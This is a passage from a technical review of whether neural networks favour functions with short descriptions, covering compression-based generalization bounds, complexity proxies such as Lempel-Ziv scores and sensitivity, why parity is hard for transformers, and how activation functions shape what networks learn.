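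For the tables, Goldblum and colleagues imposed the compression by letting training adjust only 250 to 2,000 numbers in a network with roughly 60,000 weights. The bound therefore does not show that an ordinary network, which can change all its weights freely, would end up with a function this compact. The experiment does show that compact networks fitting these tables exist and that gradient descent can find them. That isn't trivial. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, a network that fit them needed a longer description than the labels themselves, so every bound they computed was 100 percent. They claim that compressible networks generalize, but not that a network must be compressible to generalize.

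Strong compression also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reached a bound of 96.5 percent error with a description of 358 KB, and called its bounds "far from tight". Lotfi and colleagues cut the description to 46.3 KB, but the bound fell only to about 94 percent. By the formula above, a description of that length adds at most about 32 percentage points to the bound, so the compressed network must have misclassified more than 60 percent of its training images.

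*Position* (2025), an audit of generalization measures, objects to bounds of this sort. Modern networks often have almost no training error, so a bound that becomes tight by allowing a large training error arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme more than any property of the original network. The audit also found that the complexity term in the bound hardly changed as the training set grew, although a good measure should reflect how the learning problem changes with more data. For the tables, the objection is weaker where the compressed network itself predicts well, but it still applies to any conclusion about networks trained in the usual way.

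### What the description leaves out

Lotfi and colleagues count the bits needed to encode w, the list of rounded values, and any settings chosen by trial and error, such as the length of w. They take the architecture, the random seed and the compression method as given. This is legitimate because all three can be fixed before seeing the data. But the bound then uses K(h|A), the length of the shortest program that outputs h given the architecture A.

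Goldblum and colleagues included about 2.5 KB of program code when they compressed labels. For the bound, they cite Lotfi's method and do not mention adding the code. Adding it would matter for small tables. In the example with 20,000 training points, the code's 20,000 bits would raise the margin from 0.29 to 0.66, making the guarantee useless. With a million points, the margin would be only 0.09 even with the code included.

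Information that isn't counted in a network's description can greatly lower the bound on its error. Lotfi and colleagues obtained an error bound of 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10 from a random starting point. When they started from a network trained on ImageNet, the bound fell to 35.1 percent, because the description had to cover only the changes to the pretrained weights. It fell to 16.6 percent when they started from weights trained on part of CIFAR-10 itself. They reject this last figure as an explanation of generalization, because nearly all the learning has moved into the starting point, which the bound doesn't cover. An architecture supplies much less information than trained weights do, and convolutional networks weren't designed to fit airline tables, but the architecture still helps make a function short to describe.

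The architecture's effect on compressibility depends on the data. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 weights. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network found the more compact solution. When they shuffled the pixels, it became much less compressible and its generalization bound was worse than that of the fully connected network, which was unaffected. The shuffle must have been the same for every image, because otherwise the fully connected network would have done worse too. A short program could undo such a shuffle by regenerating it from its random seed, so shuffling hardly changed the Kolmogorov complexity of the labels given the images. The compression method still found a longer description for the convolutional network, because the method can express a function only through the adjustable weights of a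 fixed architecture.

A table packed into an image mostly lacks the local patterns found in photographs, so the convolutional network's success on tables suggests that it has some useful preference besides a preference for them. The experiment doesn't show that this other preference is for short programs, because a preference for functions that ignore small changes in the input could also produce solutions that fit in a random subspace and still work after rounding.

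### The same bound for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2023) applied the compression bound to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained compressed versions of it on web pages. A bound is non-vacuous if it guarantees that the model does better than guessing.

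Because neighbouring tokens depend on one another, Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the independent examples. They also had to bound the loss, because Hoeffding's inequality requires an upper limit and the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, has none. They did this by mixing a small share of the uniform distribution over all tokens into each prediction.

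| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Compressed | Original | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on errors in the next token | 96.41% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Bound on correct token missing from the top 100 | 58.34% | 100% | 99.80% |
| Bound on loss, bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured loss on held-out text, bits per token | 10.53 | 4.35 | – |

The last row shows how much worse compression makes the model. A loss of 4.35 bits corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 10.53 bits to choosing among nearly 1,500. The compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. The bound is useless for the model people would actually use, because a description of all its weights is far too long.

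The bounds depend on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, all the bounds got worse, and the one on next-token errors was no longer better than guessing. They also report that larger models obtain better bounds, which would fit the idea that size strengthens the preference for simplicity, but the evidence is thin. Across five models from 124 to 849 million weights, the bounds on the loss were 12.12, 11.96, 11.95, 12.10 and 12.01 bits. The smallest model did worst, but the others showed no steady trend. Lotfi and colleagues tuned only the smallest model thoroughly, so better bounds may be possible for the larger ones. In the 2022 experiments on images, smaller networks had better bounds.

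*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) attributes the weakness of earlier bounds to the small number of documents, which meant that models had to be compressed so heavily that they generated poor text. It instead treats tokens, which are far more numerous, as data points, and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. Such bounds are therefore not limited to toy language models. But these models were trained and tested on text, and the compression again takes place within a given architecture, so the result does not show whether the preference carries over to other kinds of data.

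### Number sequences and GPT-3

To test data other than prose, Goldblum and colleagues used integer sequences and built a small language in which they could measure complexity exactly. A formula in this language is a tree whose leaves are the number 2 or the position i, and whose branches combine them by addition, multiplication or integer division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest code for a tree that produces it. The language is so limited that one can find the shortest code by searching all small trees. Kolmogorov complexity can exceed this measure by at most a constant, the length of a description of the tree language, but it can be far lower, since a general program may use loops and other devices that the trees lack.

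They then had several versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, assign a probability to each digit of a sequence in turn, and multiplied these to get the probability of the whole sequence. To keep the comparison fair, they cut off every sequence after 30 digits.

Average probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, a pattern Goldblum and colleagues describe as "not far from the Solomonoff prior". The largest version, Davinci, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the much smaller Ada. Every version's predictions became more confident as the input included more of a sequence, and this happened faster in the large versions.

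An exponential fall in probability is weaker evidence for the Solomonoff prior than it sounds. The prior requires the probability to halve with every additional bit of program, but any other constant rate would also give a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Complex trees also tend to produce large numbers. Thirty digits cover the first 20 terms of the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, but fewer than eight terms of the seventh powers, and most of the digits in those terms belong to long numbers. A model that is poor at multiplication will give those digits low probabilities whether or not it favors simple sequences.

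Training text is the more serious rival explanation. The web contains many counting sequences, even numbers and squares, but few seventh powers. A model that had learned only these frequencies would rank the sequences in much the same order. Davinci's advantage over Ada also fits this explanation, since a larger model learns more from the same kind of text. One could separate the explanations by comparing sequences with equally small trees, such as the squares, i × i, and the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, which is i divided by 2 and rounded down. If GPT-3 strongly favoured the squares, familiarity would be part of the reason. Goldblum and colleagues report only averages for each level of complexity, which don't allow this comparison.

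The preference may still be useful even if it comes from text, because a model that has learned from prose and program code to expect simple rules can apply that expectation to numbers. But a preference learned from GPT-3's training data wouldn't show that the architecture favours short programs.

### GPT-2 with random weights

Goldblum and colleagues addressed this problem by testing GPT-2 before any training. They had it generate strings of two arbitrary tokens, called 0 and 1 here. Their measure of complexity was even simpler: the length of the shortest block that produces the string when repeated, with the last copy cut off if necessary. For example, 0000000000 has complexity 1, and 0101010101 has complexity 2.

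In one experiment, GPT-2 networks with random weights generated a million strings of ten binary tokens, with new weights drawn for each string. There are only 1,024 possible strings, so each came up often enough to estimate its probability. Low-complexity strings were exponentially more probable than complex ones, and trained networks showed the same pattern more strongly. The untrained networks also predicted the next token of simple strings better than chance, although their average accuracy over all 1,024 strings was exactly one half, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

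These averages are based on few strings at low complexity. Two strings have complexity 1, two have complexity 2, six have complexity 3 and twelve have complexity 4, so about 98 percent of the strings have complexity 5 or more. A model can strongly prefer a handful of repetitive strings and still behave almost randomly on the rest.

The experiment with 100-token strings shows that the preference is weak overall. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 strings from each source and compared the mean complexities. The mean for coin flips was 98.36.

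| GPT-2 version | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The difference between random GPT-2 and coin flips is highly statistically significant, with a t-statistic of about 40, but it is tiny. Because the samples are so large, that t-statistic corresponds to a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

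Coin flips score 98.36 and not 100 because the beginning and end of a string sometimes match by chance. If a string of 100 tokens ends with the token it began with, repeating its first 99 tokens produces the whole string, so its complexity is at most 99. Longer matches save more. Such matches save 1.64 tokens on average in coin flips and about 2.00 in random GPT-2, which accounts for the difference between their scores. Anything that makes the two ends match more often would increase the saving. For instance, it would be enough if each random network tended to write one of the two tokens more often than the other.

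Such a lopsided network would also favour the string 0000000000, even if it had no general preference for repetition. But it would not favour 0101010101 over other strings with five 0s and five 1s. Comparing those strings, or functions with equally many 1s, would therefore test for a preference for patterns more directly than the averages do.

About 1 percent of the base model's fall from 98.36 to 60.81 is present before training. The architecture may account for more than 1 percent of the final preference, because training may amplify a weak initial tendency. Still, the untrained networks are equally close to coin flips at all three sizes, and larger models show an advantage only after training. The same may be true of GPT-3. Measuring the architecture's share would require training the same network on text with most repetition removed, or training a different architecture on the same text.

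### Text models as compressors of images and sound

Text models can also be tested on real data other than text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used language models' predictions and arithmetic coding to compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Their largest model was Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text, and they used it without further training. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, so a value above 100 means the file grew.

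| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 (general-purpose) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| The same, with its weights counted | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia only, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |

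(The paper's abstract gives 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech, lower than the 48.0 and 21.0 in its results.)

Although Chinchilla is a language model, it beat compressors designed for images and sound. Delétang and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that some websites in its training data contained images or sound encoded as text. They attribute the result to in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up a pattern from its current input without changing its weights. Consistent with this, compression improved as the model read further into each 2,048-byte chunk.

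However, the result does not give a useful bound on Kolmogorov complexity at this scale. Such a bound has to include the size of the model, and 70 billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. Chinchilla would have to compress about 270 gigabytes of images before it saved any space, and about 1.3 terabytes before it did better than PNG. The figures without the weights measure how well Chinchilla predicts images and sound, given what it has already learned.

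In this study, Delétang and colleagues came closest to testing the architecture when they trained three small transformers, with 200,000 to 3.2 million weights, on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. All three compressed text well but made images and speech larger, in most cases by about half or more. From the smallest model to the largest, compressed text fell from 30.9 to 17.0 percent of its original size, while images rose from 194.0 to 215.8 percent and speech from 146.6 to 228.2 percent. A transformer with a strong built-in preference for simple sequences of any kind should have compressed the images and speech at least somewhat.

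Chinchilla is larger than these small models and was trained on more varied text, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and variety. Even its smallest version, with a billion weights, compressed speech to 24.9 percent of its original size and images to 62.2 percent, slightly worse than PNG. The general ability appears in models trained on a great deal of varied text, but not in models of the same basic design without that training.

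## Do the measures in use track Kolmogorov complexity?

The experiments so far used Lempel-Ziv complexity, the length of a repeating block, how easily the output changes, or compressed file size as proxies for the Kolmogorov complexity of functions and strings. A low score usually shows that a short description exists, but a high score may only mean that the proxy doesn't capture the pattern. The results therefore depend on which patterns each proxy can detect.

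### Proxies for Boolean functions

Lempel-Ziv complexity divides a string into phrases, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. A string of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones has three phrases: a single 0, then 63 zeros and a 1, then the remaining ones, which repeat earlier material up to the end. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the phrases N_w in both reading directions and define

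K_LZ(x) = log₂(n) · [N_w(x) + N_w(x reversed)] / 2,

where n is the length of the string. (A constant string gets log₂ n.) The factor log₂ n is roughly the number of bits in a pointer to an earlier position, from which a decoder can copy most of a phrase.

The entropy of the outputs depends only on how many of them are 1. It is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function with equally many 0s and 1s, in any order. The smallest Boolean expression is the shortest way to write the function as AND terms joined by OR, and its size is the number of operations. The time needed to find it grows quickly with the number of inputs. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, could compute it for many random networks only with ten inputs or fewer.

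The sensitivity of a function at one input is the number of single-bit flips of that input that change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs for which at least one such flip changes the output.

Average sensitivity also measures frequency. If outputs are written as +1 and −1, every Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities, each over some subset P of the inputs. The number of inputs in the subset, |P|, plays the role of a frequency. With λ_P as the weight of each parity,

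average sensitivity = Σ_P λ_P² · |P|.

The function's squared Fourier weights add up to 1, so its average sensitivity is its mean Fourier frequency. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use this identity to connect experiments on sensitivity with experiments on low-degree polynomials.

### Four functions of seven inputs

Four functions show how much these proxies can disagree: the constant function 0, the function that copies its first input, parity, and a pseudorandom function. With the inputs in numerical order, the string for parity begins 0110 1001 1001 0110, which is the start of the Thue-Morse sequence. That sequence grows by repeatedly adding a bit-flipped copy of everything so far. The pseudorandom string starts with seven 1s, and each later bit is 1 if the bits four and seven places before it differ, and 0 otherwise.

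| Measure | Constant | Copy first input | Parity | Pseudorandom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of outputs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Lempel-Ziv score | 7 | 21 | 91 | 164.5 |
| Average sensitivity (mean frequency) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3.6 |
| Critical sample ratio | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repetition length | 1 | 128 | 96 | 127 |

All four functions have programs that are short relative to their tables when the number of inputs is large, but not necessarily at this small size. A Python expression for parity, `bin(x).count("1")%2`, has 19 characters, or 152 bits, which is more than the 128-bit table it replaces. With 20 inputs, the table has over a million bits and the expression stays the same.

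Parity's Lempel-Ziv score lies between those of the copying function and the pseudorandom function. Each additional input doubles the length of the string but adds only two phrases. With 20 inputs, parity has 39 phrases and a score of 780, while coin flips score about a million. Lempel-Ziv complexity therefore correctly ranks parity as simple on long strings.

Average sensitivity instead ranks parity as more complex than a typical patternless function at every size. Parity's value is the highest possible, twice that of a typical patternless function. Its Boolean expression is also as long as possible. No two inputs with output 1 differ by a single flip, so no terms can merge, and the expression needs 64 terms with seven variables each. A patternless function needs fewer terms because some of its inputs with output 1 do differ by a single flip.

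Valle Pérez and colleagues also used generalization complexity, which adds the probability that flipping one random input bit changes the output to the probability that flipping two does. Parity scores 1, because one flip always changes its output and two flips never do. For a patternless function, each probability is about 1/2, so it also scores about 1 and the measure doesn't distinguish it from parity.

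Even the copying function looks complex on some measures, with the highest possible entropy, critical sample ratio and repetition length. Goldblum and colleagues used repetition length for the strings that GPT-2 generated, and it works well for strings made of repeated blocks. But the copying function's string, 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, has no repeating block shorter than itself. Parity has a lower repetition length because the last 32 bits of its string match the first 32.

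The pseudorandom function looks like noise on every measure in the table. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge the same failure for the digits of π, which have a high Lempel-Ziv score even though a short program can produce them.

### The order of the inputs

The Lempel-Ziv score also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues use numerical order and consider the effect negligible for any order that is easy to describe. This is true of Kolmogorov complexity, which changes by at most the length of a program that converts one order into the other.

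The proxy is less stable on short strings. A Gray code is another easily described order, in which each input differs from the previous one by a single bit flip. In this order, parity's outputs alternate (010101...), and its score drops from 91 to 21, the same as for copying the first input bit. The probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a given function does not depend on the order in which the inputs are listed, but the Lempel-Ziv score does, so a relation between the two partly reflects the choice of order.

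### Compressors and codes

General-purpose file compressors detect much the same regularities as Lempel-Ziv complexity. But they also add headers and tables, which take up more space than compression could save on a 16-byte string, so these compressors are useful only for large datasets.

Goldblum and colleagues compressed labels with a two-part code, which includes the model, while Blier and Ollivier's prequential code retrains the model as the labels are encoded. Both code lengths are upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity if the program code is counted, but how tight the bounds are depends on the learner.

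Parity shows how large this dependence is. Suppose a learner assumes that the labels are the parity of some unknown subset of the seven input bits. With the inputs in numerical order, it needs one bit for each of the seven inputs that contain a single 1, and it can predict all the other labels. The whole table then takes 7 bits to encode, compared with 128 for a learner that never gets beyond guessing. The pseudorandom string is similar, since a standard algorithm can recover its rule from the first 14 bits, but a code built on an ordinary network would probably not compress it. With a network as the learner, a short code therefore shows that the network learns the labels quickly, but not that every function with a short program would get a short code.

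### Measures for networks trained on images

For photographs nobody can list all the inputs, so researchers look at how a network's output changes between examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, propose a measure called effective degree. They draw a straight line between two data points, run the network on points along it, and fit a polynomial to the outputs,

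P(α) = Σ_k c_k T_k(2α − 1),

where α runs from 0 to 1 along the line and T_k is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree k, a standard building block that makes the fit numerically stable. The effective degree is Σ_k |c_k| · k, averaged over many pairs of data points. A network whose output changes in a straight line scores low, and one whose output oscillates scores high.

Zhang and colleagues chose polynomials because compression measures are hard to calculate for neural functions and seldom give something that training can optimize. Effective degree can be added to the training objective as a penalty, and doing so improved test results on several image and text tasks. It also predicts generalization well. For one type of image network on CIFAR-10, trained in 27 configurations, its correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.94. (They report the better of two versions of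 the measure.)

This correlation is evidence about smoothness along lines between examples, which is different from program length. If the inputs are written as −1 and +1, parity is the product of all seven, and along the line between two opposite corners it becomes u^7, where u runs from −1 to 1. In Chebyshev polynomials,

u^7 = (35 T₁ + 21 T₃ + 7 T₅ + T₇) / 64,

which has an effective degree of about 2.2. Copying the first input has an effective degree of 1 on the same line. Here the measure ranks parity as only moderately complex, but another network could compute the same Boolean function and oscillate wildly between the corners. Its effective degree would be much higher, although the function on binary inputs, and so its Kolmogorov complexity, would be identical.

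Measures based on changes in the output have another weakness, which Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, derive for functions of a single number. If the input moves by at most ε, the output changes by at most about

|f′(x)| · ε + Σ_{k≥2} M_k ε^k / k!,

where M_k bounds the k-th derivative. A large change can therefore come from high-order terms or simply from a steep slope. For a step of 0.01, the straight line 100x changes by 1 and the wave sin(10x) by at most 0.1, so the line appears more complex.

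Chang and colleagues tested two measures of simplicity on CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They gradually smoothed the activation function of one version, which should have made it simpler. An existing measure based on output changes stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 throughout. Their own measure, the ratio of the model's sensitivity to coarse image structure to its sensitivity to fine detail, rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42. In a larger version it rose from 0.57 to 1.34, with a dip along the way. The new measure is better at detecting a preference for coarse structure. But a label that depends on one pixel requires fine detail, so it would count as complex under this measure even though a very short program can compute it.

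### How well the proxies agree

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared Lempel-Ziv complexity, entropy, expression size, generalization complexity and critical sample ratio on the functions that their seven-input network produced in 100 million random draws. All five measures correlated with one another, but they were sensitive to different regularities. Some relations held in only one direction. For example, low entropy implies low Lempel-Ziv complexity, but the string 101010... has low Lempel-Ziv complexity and maximum entropy.

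Bhattamishra and colleagues made a similar comparison with 200,000 random networks on seven-bit inputs. The networks were transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. Sensitivity correlated with entropy, expression size and critical sample ratio. Functions with high sensitivity always had high entropy and a high critical sample ratio, but some functions with high entropy and a high critical sample ratio, such as the copying function, do not have high sensitivity.

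Both comparisons used functions that random networks produce. Many of these are unbalanced, insensitive and easy to compress all at once, which leaves little room for the measures to differ. The measures differ most on functions like parity, and parity almost never occurs in such samples. Agreement within the samples therefore doesn't show that the measures track Kolmogorov complexity across all functions, including the simple ones that random networks rarely produce.

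Probability falls as complexity rises on each of these measures, and Valle Pérez and colleagues take this as a sign that the result does not depend on the measure. The shared trend makes it unlikely that the bias is an artifact of Lempel-Ziv complexity, but we can't tell from it which measure describes the bias best.

### Parity under random weights

Parity could be hard for networks to learn because few weight settings compute it, or because gradient descent has trouble finding those that do. The two problems often occur together, but the evidence for each is different.

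De Palma and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, implies that wide, deep ReLU networks with random weights compute parity with a probability that is exponentially small in the number of inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled 10 million random transformers with five-bit inputs and none computed parity, although random LSTMs occasionally did. This is weak evidence on its own, because there are about 4.3 billion Boolean functions of five inputs and 10 million uniform draws would almost certainly miss parity too. The result shows that random transformers don't strongly favour parity, but not that they compute it less often than functions drawn uniformly would.

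Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a stronger result for long inputs. They consider strings with zero sensitivity, meaning that no single flip changes the output. For almost every setting of a transformer's weights, once the input length N is large enough, there are at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings, where D is the width of the network and L the number of layers. A function chosen uniformly has about one on average, and none at all with probability of about 37 percent. Parity never has any. A transformer with random weights therefore has probability zero of computing parity correctly at all lengths.

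The theorem applies equally to copying the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. Yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths, so a function with probability zero in the limit of long inputs can still be easy to learn at ordinary lengths. They call both functions provably unlearnable but explain that this holds only for sufficiently long inputs. For a network of width 4,096 with 32 layers, the formula gives about N^59. This is more than the number of N-bit strings until N exceeds about 500, so the guarantee cannot apply to shorter inputs. The proof also concerns random weights, not the path that training takes.

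### Parity under gradient descent

Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it depends on partly correct solutions scoring better than wrong ones. Parity has almost no such solutions. The parities of two different sets of inputs agree on exactly half of all input patterns, so a network that computes the parity of six of the seven relevant inputs still does no better than guessing. By contrast, for the majority function, which is 1 when most inputs are 1, copying one of seven inputs gives the right answer 66 percent of the time.

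Hahn and Rofin found a further obstacle in transformers. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, so flipping one of n input bits typically changes an average by only about 1/n. To reverse its answer, the network has to amplify this change, either with very large weights or through layer normalization, which divides a layer's values by their spread. Dividing by a spread close to zero greatly amplifies differences, but then a slight change in the weights also has a large effect.

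Hahn and Rofin's theorem makes this precise for functions with outputs of −1 and +1. They perturb the weights of a transformer by a very small random amount and take the mean squared change in its output. For long inputs, this change is at least about

(average sensitivity) / n,

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width of the network. For parity the ratio is 1, however small the perturbation. For copying the first bit it is 1/n, and for majority it is proportional to 1/√n, so both go to zero as inputs grow. Weight settings that compute parity on long inputs are thus isolated points in a landscape of settings that do not.

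In experiments with 4 to 30 input bits, the effect of small perturbations grew steadily with length for parity. For copying, majority and averaging, it was orders of magnitude smaller and grew little. Parity on 25 bits is hard for transformers, but some learned it, and their error fell suddenly when they became highly sensitive to their weights. Hahn and Rofin note that their theory covers very long inputs and the shape of the error landscape, not the training process.

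Parity stops being difficult for a transformer when it writes out the intermediate results. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays small, and the networks remained stable even with around 300 bits. A program that prints all these results is about as long as one that prints only the last, so program length can't be what made parity difficult.

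### Short programs or smooth functions?

Critics of the simplicity claim argue that networks are biased toward smooth functions, whose outputs change little when the input changes a little. This bias helps networks interpolate between known examples, but not necessarily find a rule that applies beyond those examples. Every smooth function on a long list of inputs can be described more briefly than by listing its full table, but many functions with short programs are not smooth.

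Smoothness doesn't fully describe the bias either. A fully connected network trained to copy binary numbers from its inputs to its outputs typically fails on even numbers if it has seen only odd ones. The last digit is always 1 in the training data, so the network can fit the data by always outputting 1 there. The copying rule is as smooth as a non-constant rule can be, since each output digit depends on one input digit. It also has a very short program, because a single instruction covers all the digits. But a fully connected network has separate weights for each output, so it can't represent that instruction once and reuse it for every digit.

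The best reply from supporters is that the proxies err only by overstating complexity. A list of phrases, a Boolean expression and a prequential code each describe a function fully enough to rebuild it, so a low score guarantees low Kolmogorov complexity, apart from constant factors. Low sensitivity also gives a guarantee if it holds at every input. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a theorem that if a function's sensitivity never exceeds k, its values within 2k flips of any one input determine the whole function. With 20 inputs and k = 2, that is 6,196 values instead of more than a million. The functions that small random networks produce most often therefore have short descriptions, and experimenters can establish this without computing K.

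Supporters can also point out that parity does not contradict the coding argument, which only sets an upper limit on probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues go further and suggest that the bias follows a stronger notion of simplicity than Lempel-Ziv complexity. Their network did better than guessing on some target functions with the highest Lempel-Ziv scores, but not on truly random targets. But they obtained those high-scoring targets by drawing random weights for the same network. Functions drawn this way tend to be likely under the network's prior, whatever the reason, and that reason could be low sensitivity.

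The reply successfully defends the claim that frequent functions are simple, but not the formula P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)) if K means Kolmogorov complexity. Parity and copying the first input both have programs whose length hardly depends on the number of inputs, so under the formula the ratio of their probabilities would stay within a fixed range as the number of inputs grows. In wide, deep ReLU networks, the probability of parity instead shrinks exponentially, and no choice of constants makes the formula fit this. The formula may still be a good approximation for Lempel-Ziv scores in small networks like those Mingard and colleagues tested.

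The pseudorandom function is weaker evidence against networks than parity is. If secure cryptographic generators exist, no efficient learner can predict all sequences with short programs, so failure on such sequences only shows that networks fall short of Solomonoff's uncomputable ideal. Solving linear equations, by contrast, is a simple and fast way to learn parity from a few examples. The bias against parity therefore comes from the networks' own design and training, and its strength might vary between designs.

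## Do different architectures prefer the same functions?

If all networks shared one bias toward functions that short programs can compute, changing the activation function or the whole architecture should make little difference to which functions they favour. Researchers have tried both changes in untrained and trained networks.

### Changing the parts of a random network

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues examined the functions that small fully connected networks compute when their weights are drawn at random. Each network had two inputs between −1 and 1 and a single output, so its outputs on a grid of input points form a greyscale picture. The picture is a smooth gradient if the output changes slowly, and has fine stripes or speckles if it oscillates rapidly.

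Teney and colleagues scored each function on three complexity measures. For the first, they broke the function into waves and took the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave:

C = Σ_k f̃(k) · k / Σ_k f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. The second measure does the same with polynomials of increasing degree. The third is a form of Lempel-Ziv complexity. The three measures correlated closely.

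Almost every random ReLU network scored low on complexity, whatever its depth and even with weights ten times the usual size. In networks using tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. It also rose in networks using bell-shaped or sine activation functions. Larger weights only rescale the outputs of a ReLU layer, but in a tanh layer they turn a gentle slope into a sharp step, and further layers combine these steps into finer patterns.

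Other components also mattered:

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Keep complexity low at any depth |
| Gating (multiplying two internal signals) | Raises complexity, even with ReLU |
| Extra width | None |

Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture prefers a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. As an extreme case, they built a network that adds up waves of fixed frequencies and favours none of them. With random weights, it produces images that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless. Chiang's finding that random networks generalize once they fit the training data does not hold for this architecture.

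The experiment refutes the idea that every network has a simplicity bias, but it is weaker evidence against a bias shared by all common architectures. Most of the weight sizes that made tanh networks complex are larger than people use for initialization, though Teney and colleagues argue that the large internal values of trained networks would have the same effect. They also found that different activation functions produced visibly different patterns that the complexity scores did not capture.

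The differences persisted after training. In one task, the inputs were integers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on whether their sum, modulo M, fell in the lower half of its range. ReLU networks fit the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but they generalized only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a constant that multiplies the activation function's input. The best constant was larger for smaller M.

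Changing a single number turns a program for one version into a program for another, so the three versions have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, but they differ in how often the label changes as the sum grows. The ReLU networks' failures therefore correlated with this frequency rather than with program length.

Teney and colleagues also varied the activation function of untrained GPT-2 models and had each model generate 100-token sequences by always choosing the most probable next token. Models with ReLU generated simpler sequences than those with the default function, GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU), while models with tanh or sine generated more complex ones. How strongly an untrained transformer prefers simple sequences therefore depends partly on its activation function, which a designer can easily replace.

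### Matching the activation function to the task

Even if ReLU networks favour simple functions, that bias may not be best for every task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the best activation function for each dataset. They represented each function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current function, and an outer loop moved the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round began with new random weights, so the function could not adapt to one network.

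On four standard image classification datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search barely improved on ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a similar function that many transformers use. When it started from a flat line, it found a very different, wave-shaped function that worked about as well.

The result changed when the network had to output the class as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. ReLU networks became less accurate, and the learned activation functions clearly helped. To measure complexity, Teney and colleagues moved in a straight line from one training image to another and added up the rises and falls in the network's output. More complex networks did better on the numerical version, but complexity made little difference to classification.

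The two versions use the same images and labels. A very short program converts a class into its number, so K(Y|X) is nearly identical for both, yet they work best with different activation functions. This is probably because class numbers in a dataset like CIFAR-10 are arbitrary, so a single output has to jump between values unrelated to how similar the images are.

On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, but networks with learned activation functions were about as accurate. Learning a separate function for each input column improved accuracy further, sometimes beyond that of the trees. The best level of complexity varied across datasets, and ReLU did quite well where it was low. This qualifies Goldblum and colleagues' finding that an image network performed well on tables, since a network can do well on a dataset even when another bias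 would suit that dataset better.

Complexity also did not fully explain accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same complexity. Two architectures can therefore prefer different functions of equal complexity.

### Can one transformer suit every task?

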